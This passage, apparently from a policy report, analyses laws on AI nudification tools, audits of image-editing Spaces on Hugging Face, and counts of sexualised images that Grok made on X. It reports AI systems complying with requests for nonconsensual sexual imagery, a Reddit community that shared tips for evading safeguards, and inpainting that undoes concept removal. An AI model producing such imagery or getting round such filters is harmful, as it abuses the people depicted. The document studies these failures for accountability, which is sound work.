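The safeguards condition protects companies only from action by the attorney general. The victim can sue the provider or developer separately, and that part of the Act doesn't mention safeguards. Read literally, it could require a company that stops 99.9% of attempts to pay damages to the woman in the picture that got through, though courts may read a limit into it.

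Other states have drawn the line elsewhere, as Mai and colleagues describe:

| State law | Which tools it covers |
|---|---|
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | AI systems that someone develops or distributes with the sole intent of producing the illegal material |
| Tennessee HB 0769 | Tools and services designed to create CSAM |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Services that let users nudify an identifiable person, unless this takes substantial skill from the user |

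A popular photo editor with weak filters would fall outside the Texas and Tennessee laws because it wasn't built for abuse. It could still fall under Minnesota's law, which depends on what the service does.

### Publication and removal under federal law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require providers of image generators to prevent abuse. Its criminal provisions apply to people who publish intimate images or threaten to. Its other main provisions require platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platform requirements.

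If a man uses a chatbot to undress a photograph of his colleague and keeps the result on his phone, she can't use the Act against him or the chatbot's operator. If he posts it, she can have it removed, but she has to find it first. He can then generate another version in under a minute, and because it won't be identical to the first, she may need to request removal again.

Removal is still useful because it works for real photographs as well as fakes, and for images from open-weight models that no operator can filter. It can't replace a safeguard, because it begins after the harm has occurred.

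### Legal terms without a technical test

Both kinds of law rely on terms that engineers can't yet measure reliably. Mai and colleagues reviewed the law in the United States and in England and Wales and described the technical problems these terms create.

The law still doesn't settle how close a likeness must be for a person to count as identifiable. A regulator can partly avoid the question by testing edits of uploaded photographs, where the person's identity is already known.

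The simplest way to test whether a model can produce illegal imagery is to ask it to, but that risks creating the imagery, so some researchers look inside the model instead. In one method, they feed random noise through an image generator fitted with a small add-on file, record the signals in its inner layers without producing a picture, and train a classifier to recognise the patterns typical of add-ons made for CSAM. These methods recognise categories of content, but nobody has shown that they can reliably detect an add-on made to undress one particular woman.

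Capability can also depend on how someone uses the model. Mai and colleagues cite research in which inpainting, the redrawing of part of a picture, brought back nudity that concept removal seemed to have eliminated. A good score on text prompts may therefore not carry over to nudification. A law can't sensibly ban inpainting itself, because it also has ordinary uses, such as removing strangers from holiday photographs.

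The Crime and Policing Act creates an offence of making or adapting "a thing" for use in creating CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison, though this part had not come into force by August 2026. Prosecutors would find it easier to prove the intended use of a tool that its maker had advertised for abuse than of an unlabelled model on a seized laptop. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions under such generator laws in either jurisdiction. One proposal is to measure how much easier a tool makes the crime compared with what is already available, but a controlled trial would itself involve committing the crime.

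American guidance counts data that someone can convert into a picture as a picture, so that offenders can't escape the law by compressing their files. Whether a model's parameters count is much less clear, because they contain patterns learned from millions of pictures rather than one exact picture, as a compressed file does. In one experiment on 350,000 of the most duplicated pictures in a training set, researchers recovered only 109 near-copies from a model, or about 0.03%. Small add-ons trained on a few pictures may memorise more, but researchers have studied them less.

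Courts have long applied words like "reasonable" and "adequate" to products such as brakes and ladders, and they can compare a company's safeguards with its competitors'. For CSAM, though, they may find little to compare, because few companies discuss their red-teaming publicly, as Mithani reported.

### Should the law set a number?

Lawmakers could replace "adequate" with a pass mark, such as no more than 1% of forbidden requests succeeding. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, don't propose a number, but one might address their warning that companies would interpret "effectiveness" differently under earlier drafts of the European ban. They also wanted providers to explain how their safeguards work and how well, in enough detail for outside experts to check. A pass mark would let a small company know whether it complied before launching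 a product, and would let a regulator act on a bad result without waiting for thousands of victims.

However, a numerical limit is reliable only if the test has enough prompts and restricts repeat attempts. Suppose a regulator tests a service with 193 prompts, the likely size of OpenAI's sexual category, and sets a failure limit of 1%, which allows one failure. If failures are independent, a service with a true failure rate of 2%, twice the limit, passes 10% of the time. If its developer may take the test ten times and submit the best result, its chance of passing rises to 65%. A service with a true rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, has a 25% chance of failing the test on its first try. With 2,000 prompts and a single attempt, the chance of passing the first service and the chance of failing the second are both well below 1%.

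A developer can still prepare for a larger test. The image editors that Yang and colleagues studied seemed to react to individual words, and a company could easily train a filter to block the wording of a published test while still letting other wordings through. The regulator would have to keep the prompts secret and replace them regularly. It would also have to include the bikini edits and other borderline pictures that the law covers, or companies would have little reason to work on them.

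A pass mark could also lead companies to block lawful sexual expression. A service that refuses every request involving skin would pass any test that counts only forbidden pictures. The European ban has the same imbalance. Companies can be fined up to €35 million for allowing forbidden pictures, but they face no fine for refusing a life drawing, a nude of an invented person or an adult performer's picture of herself. Seck and Maier add that checking consent could expose sex workers to the privacy risks of identity verification. Also limiting how many permitted requests a service may refuse would at least make blanket blocking visible. Somebody would then have to decide which requests count as permitted, and people disagree about that much more than about whether to forbid faking a nude of a classmate.

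A pass mark therefore makes more sense as a minimum than as a guarantee of compliance. A company that failed would have to improve its safeguards, while one that passed could still be liable if it ignored a bypass that users were openly sharing. This keeps most of the benefit of a checkable rule and gives companies less reason to stop improving once they pass.

For CSAM, even a minimum standard would be hard to enforce at present. Companies would commit a crime by directly measuring how often their safeguards fail, so a regulator can't require them to prove a failure rate. Any figure would have to be based on proxies until authorised testing begins.

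## Independent audits of image tools

An outside auditor usually has the same access as any customer. The auditor sends a request and gets back a picture, a refusal or an error message. When a request is stopped, the auditor, unlike the developer, can't tell whether the language model refused, a prompt filter blocked the text or an output classifier rejected the finished picture.

A company can change a filter overnight without renaming the model, so an audit's findings apply only to the service tested, as it was on that date. The company may also close an auditor's account because the testing looks like abuse, which limits the number of attempts.

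Independent auditors choose their own requests and decide what counts as a failure. An auditor can, for example, devote an entire test to whether a tool will undress a real person in an uploaded photograph. OpenAI's published results have no separate figure for this.

Some auditors study models without running them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the metadata of thousands of model variants on the hosting sites Hugging Face and Civitai. This method can cover far more models than testing by hand, but a model's description is only evidence of what its uploader intended, and the uploader of a general photo editor may not mention that it can undress people.

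AI Forensics used three other methods in its July 2026 audit of Hugging Face, which then hosted over 2.9 million models. The audit focused on Spaces, small web applications that let anyone run a model in a browser. Hugging Face had about 1.5 million Spaces.

A Space often runs an open-weight model, but its users don't need to download the weights. Their requests pass through software that the Space's author wrote, so the author could add a prompt filter and an output classifier that users can't switch off, as in a closed service.

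### Looking for filters in the code

Many Spaces have public source code, so auditors can inspect their safeguards in a way they can't with ChatGPT. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces on 25 June 2026, up to 100 for each of 14 kinds of generative task. They then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to look for moderation in the code of every Space that produced images or video.

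It found output moderation in 3% of the Spaces and input moderation in none. Senator Maggie Hassan's letter to Hugging Face, released by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), puts the number of Spaces at nearly 500, so about 15 moderated their output. Most of these used Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker, which missed many sexual images in the tests by Qu and colleagues.

Bouchaud and Semenzin don't report how accurately GLM-5.2 recognised filters, but its mistakes are unlikely to change the conclusion. If it detected only half of the output filters, the true share would still be just 6%.

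A more serious limitation is that a Space's code doesn't show every safeguard. Some Spaces may send requests to another company's server, which could run a filter that doesn't appear in the Space's code. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out that the platform, the model's publisher, the application's developer and the company running the model can all be different parties. A model may also have safeguards in its parameters, such as concept removal. The 3% is therefore the share of popular Spaces whose developers had visibly added an output check. Some of the other 97% might not produce nonconsensual sexual imagery.

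### One plain request to nine editors

Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models that powered the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model the same AI-generated picture of a woman and one plainly worded request to undress her, without trying to get around any safeguards. Seven of the nine returned an undressed version.

The audit shows that seven of the nine models had the capability, but it is much weaker evidence about image editors in general. Even if the nine had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of editors that comply would run from 40% to 97%. The sample wasn't random, because Bouchaud and Semenzin took the top results from Hugging Face's default ranking, which sorts by "relevance". Several news reports called the nine the most popular or most used, but the audit didn't measure that. Someone looking for a tool will probably try the top results,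 so for that person they matter more than a random selection.

The other two models may not be safe either. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't explain why those models failed to comply, and the cause could be a safeguard, a misunderstanding or chance on the single attempt. Seven of nine is therefore a minimum for this group, because rewording or repeating the request could only have raised the number.

Using an image of an AI-generated woman probably made little difference to the result, since an image editor with no filter has no mechanism for treating a real photograph differently.

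### A week of requests to a decoy

The harm done by an image editor that can undress people depends on whether users ask it to. Outsiders can't normally see these requests, so AI Forensics published its own image-editing Spaces. They looked like working tools but only logged each request and returned an error message.

In one week, the decoys logged 1,081 requests in 33 languages, excluding duplicates. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that reads text and images, sorted the requests into categories. Bouchaud and Semenzin published the results as percentages of several different totals, which are easy to confuse, so the counts below are calculated from those percentages.

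| Kind of request | Published share | Share of what | Approximate number | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% | All requests | 789 | 73% |
| Undress or sexualise the person in the upload | 83% | Sexual requests | 655 | 61% |
| The same, with a woman as the target | 95% | The 655 above | 622 | 58% |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% | Sexual requests | 53 | 5% |
| Showing a recognisable public figure | 3.6% | All requests | 39 | 4% |

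Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* stated that 83% of the requests were to undress the person in the picture. The correct figure is about 61%, which also includes requests to sexualise someone without undressing them.

The figures for minors are harder to reconcile. In July, Bouchaud and Semenzin reported that 53 requests involved minors, which was 6.7% of sexual requests and about 4.9% of all requests. In an August technical note, Bouchaud and Faddoul wrote that the requests targeted children "in up to 4.5% of cases", without making clear whether they meant all requests, which would be about 49, or only sexual ones, which would be about 36. They don't explain the difference from the July figure. The safest reading is that a few dozen requests in one week sought sexual imagery of children.

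Gemma's labelling mistakes also matter more for the figure on minors than for the headline figure. Bouchaud and Semenzin checked a subset of its labels by hand but published no error rates. If Gemma recognised 95% of sexual requests and wrongly labelled 5% of the others as sexual, the true share of sexual requests would be about 76% instead of 73%.

If 90% of the minors were recognised but 3% of the adults were mistaken for minors, the true share of sexual requests targeting minors would be 4.3% instead of 6.7%. If no adults were mistaken for minors but 30% of the minors were missed, the true share would be 9.6%. Young adults are easy to mistake for teenagers, so a published error rate for age would have been especially useful.

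### Who was asking, and about whom

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound on the share of requests to such Spaces that are sexual, because they never advertised their decoys for sexual use. That is reasonable if the comparison is with Spaces labeled as adult. The decoys also instructed users not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to, which may have deterred some abusers.

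But the error messages could have pushed the figure up. Removing duplicates doesn't remove reworded requests, and someone who wants a particular sexual picture may try more wordings than someone who wants a background removed. If each person seeking sexual content sent five different requests and everyone else sent two, about 158 people would have made the 789 sexual requests and 146 people the other 292. Only 52% of users would then have been seeking sexual content. AI Forensics deliberately recorded no accounts or network addresses, so it can't count the users. The requests were in 33 languages, which makes it unlikely that a handful of people sent most of them.

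The result also can't be applied to image editing as a whole, because Spaces may attract an unusually large share of the people who want sexual edits. Anyone can make simple edits, such as brightening a photograph, with the software on their phone, but people whose requests ChatGPT refuses have a reason to look for an alternative.

The largest uncertainty is who was in the pictures. Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that they don't know how many of the people were real and how many were AI-generated, and some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves. If half of the 655 requests to undress or sexualise someone involved real people, and 4% of those came from users asking about themselves, as in the sample of Grok conversations on X, about 314 requests would have been for nonconsensual sexual imagery. That is 29% of all the requests the decoys received, compared with the 61% in the table.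 The one-half share is a guess, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Bouchaud and Semenzin think it highly likely that the users believed the tool worked and were trying to make nonconsensual pictures of real people. This seems right for many of them, but the logs aren't enough to confirm it for any particular request.

A decoy measures demand without producing abusive pictures, so it is one of the few ways outsiders can study requests about children. It still carries legal risk because users can upload illegal pictures to it. Some users also unknowingly became subjects in an experiment, although AI Forensics kept no information that identified them.

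The results from the audit's three parts can't be multiplied to estimate how many abusive pictures people make on Hugging Face. Each part used a different set of Spaces, and none measured how much traffic the editing tools that worked receive.

### Could Hugging Face filter everything?

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and all sexual content involving minors. AI Forensics told Hugging Face about its findings before publishing them and included some of the company's feedback in the report.

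According to Hassan's letter, which cites WIRED's coverage, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools use safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible.

Paul Bouchaud, who led the AI Forensics research, told WIRED that Hugging Face applied no platform-level safeguards and that most developers chose not to add their own, according to Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026).

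Hugging Face's objection has some merit. A Space can contain almost any code. It may accept pictures in an unusual format, combine several models or send the work elsewhere, so no single filter is guaranteed to check every request and result.

Bouchaud and Faddoul proposed that Hugging Face test the Spaces instead of watching their users. They found that 83% of the 55 top "trending" image-editing Spaces used Gradio, a common toolkit for building such applications, which lets other programs send requests automatically. (This figure is unrelated to the 83% from the decoys.) Hugging Face could therefore send most Spaces a test picture and check whether the result is a sexual picture with the same face. AI Forensics built a prototype that did this, and in August 2026 it found multiple Spaces that could undress people.

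The prototype shows that Hugging Face could find many of the offending tools without checking users' requests. It doesn't refute the claim that the company can't filter every request, because it doesn't check any. Bouchaud and Faddoul don't report how many Spaces the prototype tested, how many it missed or how many it wrongly flagged. A Space's author could add a filter before a test and remove it afterwards, so Hugging Face would have to repeat the tests at unpredictable times.

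If seven of nine leading image editors fail an audit, removing every tool that fails would take away many that people also use to restore old photographs. Requiring developers to add an output classifier would be less drastic. It would preserve ordinary uses and probably stop most people who type a plain request for nonconsensual sexual imagery, though not those who download the model.

In July 2025, Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the models that reporters had sent it for Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. That same month, 404 Media found thousands of re-uploaded likeness models on the site. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen add-on files for making nude pictures of prominent people in and around politics. Most of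 the users from the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts. One would expect this from a platform that acts on reports but doesn't search for such files itself.

### Questions an auditor can't answer

Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July 2026, two days after the audit came out. Several of her questions asked for facts that no outsider can measure:

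- What review did an image-editing Space go through before the public could use it?
- How many Spaces had the company identified as able to generate nonconsensual sexual imagery, and how many had it removed?
- Had it tried to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform, and what specific technical limits had stopped it?

She also asked how victims could notify the company that someone had used a hosted tool against them, and set a deadline of 20 August.

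The question about technical limits is probably the most useful. "Not technically possible" could mean that a filter would miss some Spaces, that it would cost too much or that it would break harmless applications. A filter that covers 83% of popular Spaces would miss some but would still be well worth having.

In France, the High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. AI Forensics drew no legal conclusions. The European ban on such systems took effect four months after the audit, so the audit can't show whether the same Spaces comply now. Responsibility for the platform has also shifted to the chipmaker Nvidia, which has bought Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears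 to be hosting a load of models*, argues that the purchase makes Hugging Face's enforcement of its content policy even more of an issue.

### Bikini edits in mainstream chatbots

In news coverage of the audit, Stan (2026; *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*) and Europa Press contrasted Hugging Face with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they said refuse this kind of request. The contrast is plausible because both companies run filters around their models, and Yang and colleagues found that Alibaba's hosted editor blocked many edits that its open-weight counterpart allowed. But AI Forensics reported no tests of Gemini or ChatGPT, so its report can't show how large the difference is.

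The contrast also depends on what the user asks for. For example, WIRED reported in December 2025 on bikini edits made with Google's and OpenAI's chatbots. The US Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) describes one case from that report. In a Reddit community devoted to sharing tips for evading AI safeguards, a user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for a version showing her in a bikini. Another user soon made and shared one. Reddit later removed the community for breaking its rules.

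A chatbot can refuse every request for nudity and still make pictures like those in WIRED's cases. AI Forensics counted an edit as a failure if the woman ended up undressed, so a service that passed its test could still fail one based on those cases.

Unlike a test with one plain request, WIRED's cases are evidence of what motivated users can do once they share their methods, but the cases don't provide a failure rate.

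The senators wrote to six companies, including Google's parent, Alphabet, but not OpenAI. They asked whether the companies' definitions of nonconsensual intimate imagery covered sexually suggestive pictures without nudity, and what they did to block such edits. The letter describes no changes by Google or OpenAI in response to WIRED's findings. ChatGPT Images 2.5 checks the picture and instruction together, which is the kind of safeguard needed against these edits, but OpenAI's card reports no separate result for them.

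An outside audit could supply that result. The auditors would need photographs of adults who had agreed to take part, a fixed set of requests ranging from swimwear to nudity, and about 300 attempts at each request to show a success rate below 1%. They would also have to record the date and the model's version, and repeat the tests whenever either company released a new version.

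## Sexualised images made with Grok on X

There is more public evidence of these edits by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, than by other mainstream chatbots, because Grok posts its pictures publicly. Since December 2024, X users have been able to bring Grok into a public conversation, and it replies in the same thread.

### The surge and the restrictions

Cases of people using Grok to undress women in photographs surfaced in May 2025. In August, xAI added a mode to Grok's website that allows adult content, including full nudity, according to AI Forensics' policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Requests in X's public threads to undress people grew throughout December, and on 29 December X added a feature for altering real photographs, The Independent reported.

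Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

On 8 January (9 January according to most other sources), X limited image generation by Grok's X account to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that nobody could use the account any longer to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

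After the first step, anyone could still alter pictures with a separate editing button on X. Conger and colleagues found that after the second, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website still generated sexual content in private, and by 19 March xAI had limited image generation there to paying users.

### Blocks and investigations

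| Authority | Action in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January | Restored access on 23 January, after X added safety measures |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January | Lifted the block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove some tools |
| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices on 3 February | Musk did not attend a hearing on 20 April; the investigation continued |
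| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Investigated Grok's image generation | Found in June that it had violated Canadian privacy law |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January | No decision by the October update |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X in January | No decision by early December |

India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content, review Grok's technology and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. California's attorney general and the data-protection authorities of Britain and Ireland also opened investigations. People depicted in the images, including three teenagers from Tennessee and a British member of parliament, have sued xAI.

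The British investigation covers X but not xAI, which Ofcom decided in February was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists X's duties to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. In October, Ofcom began deciding whether X had met its duties, and narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, but it must first issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

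The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X classified the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The EU's separate ban on AI systems that make such imagery took effect in December 2026, so it does not apply to what X did in January.

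### Three counts of the surge

The earliest large count was AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). It covered 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, labelled by Google's Gemini model. In 53% of the images, someone was wearing minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Gemini recognised a public figure in only 6% of the images, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

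Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and another to judge whether the images were sexual. They checked a selection by hand and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December and 8 or 9 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. By that definition, 12,995 images (65%) were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to all 4.6 million gives an estimate of about 3 million sexualised images.

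These last two estimates are closer than they look because the Center's total includes men and children. The Center counted almost two million images of women, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

The Center's figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children comes from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could widen that range considerably. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire in a sample of the same size, which would correspond to about 7,000 out of 4.6 million. The two samples cover different days and use different definitions, so the safest conclusion is that Grok made thousands of such images, possibly tens of thousands.

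The figure of 23,000 is an extrapolation that could be too high or too low, so it is not a minimum, as Vergnolle describes it. Vergnolle also describes the 23,000 as CSAM, but the definition used for the estimate includes swimwear, whereas American law requires sexually explicit conduct.

The totals also don't separate nonconsensual images from other sexualised ones. The Center's definition of "sexualised" covers Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, and any holiday photograph that already showed swimwear when somebody asked Grok to change the background. Many of the images were very probably nonconsensual, though. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, of which 95.3% were replies. In 97.5% of those replies, the person was responding to someone else's post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image.

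Other estimates vary even more. The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the detection company Copyleaks conservatively counted about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, looking only at the stream of images it observed. The Center's total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute.

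### What Grok still made in February and March

The most detailed study began five weeks after the second restriction. At random times of day from 19 February to 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues used ten research accounts to visit the page that lists Grok's replies. Each visit returned about 20 of the latest conversations, for a total of 2,039,067. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041.

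The researchers used an open-weight vision-language model, Qwen3.5, to search those 50,041 conversations for ones in which the user explicitly asked for nonconsensual sexual imagery and Grok produced it. The model flagged 2,643 conversations. One person then reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 58%.

Those 1,526 cases are 3.05% of the conversations with an available image. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The daily share fluctuated, with one peak slightly above 6%, but confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access to Grok before the study began.

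The range from 2.94% to 3.05% reflects only the uncertainty about those 57 conversations, so the estimate is less precise than it looks. Missed cases could affect it much more. To check the model, three researchers labelled 100 conversations it had flagged and 100 it hadn't. The model had caught over 98% of the positive cases on each question, which implies about one miss per question.

But the full dataset had 18 times as many unflagged conversations as flagged ones, so even a low miss rate would leave out many cases. If one in 100 of the 47,398 unflagged conversations was a missed case, there would be about 470 more cases, and the overall share would be 4.0%. Checking 100 conversations isn't enough to rule out a miss rate several times higher.

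Deleted pictures add further uncertainty. The share would be 5.8% if all 1,436 conversations with missing images were abusive, and 3.0% if none were. Neither extreme is likely, but users and moderators presumably delete abusive pictures more often than harmless ones.

The sampling method may also have lowered the estimate. Each visit returned about the same number of conversations no matter how busy Grok was, so conversations from quiet times were more likely to be included. If abuse is more common at busy times, the sample understates it.

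A small group of users produced much of the imagery. The 170 users with at least two confirmed cases accounted for 56% of the 1,526 cases, and the nine most active for 20%. Suspending those nine after their first confirmed picture would have prevented 300 cases.

### Kinds of edit and the people targeted

Fontana and colleagues used a language model to group the confirmed requests into 11 overlapping categories:

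| Kind of edit | Share of the 1,526 conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing or more exposed skin | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothes or increasing nudity | 42.2% |
| A particular costume | 28.4% |
| Added effects, props or people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or viewing angle | 20.2% |
| A different material or more transparent clothing | 14.7% |
| Enlarged body parts | 10.3% |
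| A different cut of garment | 9.9% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| A changed face or expression | 5.1% |

Three quarters of the conversations fell into at least two categories. Fewer than half involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, so a filter that looked only for nudity would probably have missed many of the conversations. Users who wanted a particular costume typically attached one picture of the person and another of the clothes.

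X's restriction on bikinis may have led some users to choose other outfits, which would help explain the low figure for swimwear. But the researchers have no figures from before the restriction, so they can't show that swimwear's share fell.

The abuse targeted a single person in 85.9% of the conversations, and 80.9% of the people targeted appeared feminine. The model classified 25.1% of the targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities, 22.7% as private individuals, and the rest as adult performers, politicians and others.

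The model's role labels are only a rough guide. In a sample the researchers checked, 52% were correct, and the model often confused private individuals with content creators.

### Why 65% minus 3% is not the effect of the restrictions

The Center's 65% and the 3% from Fontana and colleagues measure different things, so comparing them does not show that X's restrictions eliminated 95% of the problem.

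| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | Images of anyone in a sexual position, revealing clothes or sexualised fluid | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | Images of anyone in minimal attire | Below 10% |
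| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user explicitly requested nonconsensual sexual imagery and Grok complied | About 3% |

Fontana and colleagues use a much narrower definition than the Center. They count a picture of someone who was already wearing a bikini only if the user asked Grok to sexualise it, whereas the Center counts it either way. Their figure would therefore have been lower even if Grok and its users had behaved identically in both periods.

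The Center sampled individual images, while Fontana and colleagues used a page of recent replies to sample conversations, which can each contain several images.

Images in some samples had more time to be deleted before researchers studied them. Bouchaud collected images within about a week of their creation, when most of the offending content was still online. Fontana and colleagues lost 1,436 conversations because the pictures had disappeared before they could analyse them.

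The periods differ in other ways besides the restrictions. Musk's picture and the publicity around it drew people to the feature, and some of them would have lost interest even without the restrictions. By February, only paying users could generate images through Grok's X account, and they may want different pictures than other users do.

The percentage of generated images that are abusive also doesn't measure how often Grok refuses abusive requests. Suppose users make 1,000 requests, of which 300 are abusive. If Grok refuses 278 of those and fulfils everything else, 22 of its 722 images are abusive, or 3%. The share is the same if users make 722 requests, of which 22 are abusive, and Grok refuses none. Fontana and colleagues studied only conversations in which Grok generated an image, so their 3% is consistent with either a strong safeguard or none.

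AI Forensics reports that the share of images with minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 or 14 January. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement, and it is good evidence that Grok's public output changed quickly. It doesn't show why, partly because X didn't announce its restriction on revealing clothing until the 14th and may have introduced it earlier without saying so.

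Limiting image generation to paying users could also explain much of the fall. Verified users, who usually pay for their status, made 22% of the images before the limit and almost all of them afterwards. If only 10% of verified users' images had shown minimal attire in December, the figure for everyone else would have been 65%, giving the observed 53% overall. Excluding everyone else would then have cut the overall figure to 10% without any new filter. AI Forensics could test this explanation by publishing the December figure for verified users alone.

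To measure the effect of the restrictions properly, researchers would need random samples of requests, including refused ones, from before and after each restriction. They would also need the users' paid status and copies of the images saved before deletion. The same people would have to label both samples by the same definition. Researchers could then compare how often Grok complied with similar requests from similar users and, separately, how many abusive requests people made.

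xAI could also run the same requests, with photographs of consenting adults, through the December and late-January versions of the system. Any difference in compliance would then come from the system itself, since the requests would be identical.

X declined a request from Fontana and colleagues for data under the Digital Services Act, so they collected public conversations without its permission. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that the company also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated systems.

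Ofcom has more power because companies must by law answer its requests for information. It also planned tests of X and Grok for February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. If published, the results will cover the same weeks as the study by Fontana and colleagues.

### Tests after the restrictions

Reuters tests found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International. The chatbots in Ren's experiment reliably acted on a stated lack of consent when they had an explicit rule about permission.

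Grok's private tools produced more explicit material than its public account. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it appeared to show minors, and AI Forensics reported this to French authorities. AI Forensics didn't present the conversations as a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common such content was. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used Grok's app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

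In June 2026, WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. Old pictures can stay online after a company fixes the generator, so their presence is evidence of poor removal, but not necessarily of a failed filter. Only pictures made after the restriction, such as those in the Reuters tests and the study by Fontana and colleagues, can show that the filter failed.

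When news organisations asked xAI for comment in January, it sent an automated reply reading "Legacy Media Lies". X said anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. On 14 January, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok. Bouchaud's 30 images don't contradict that, because the girls and young women in them were minimally dressed and not fully nude, but the images were still sexualised.

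### Failed filters and deliberate choices

The January images provide little evidence about how well filters can work, because the filters seem to have done very little to block them. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, so users didn't need to get around any safeguard.

Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them, in pursuit of speed, edginess and market value. Internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. That supports a charge of neglect but doesn't establish who decided to leave out which safeguard. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post by Grok about "lapses in safeguards", but the post doesn't establish this either, because a chatbot can generate an apology without information about what its developer did.

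The evidence of technical failure is stronger after 14 January, by which time X had stated a rule against putting real people in revealing clothing and promised to enforce it. About 640 of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues confirmed involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, which the rule should have stopped. Some of the others may have been outside the rule, because a changed pose or expression can sexualise someone without changing her clothes. A better filter for revealing clothing wouldn't catch those changes.

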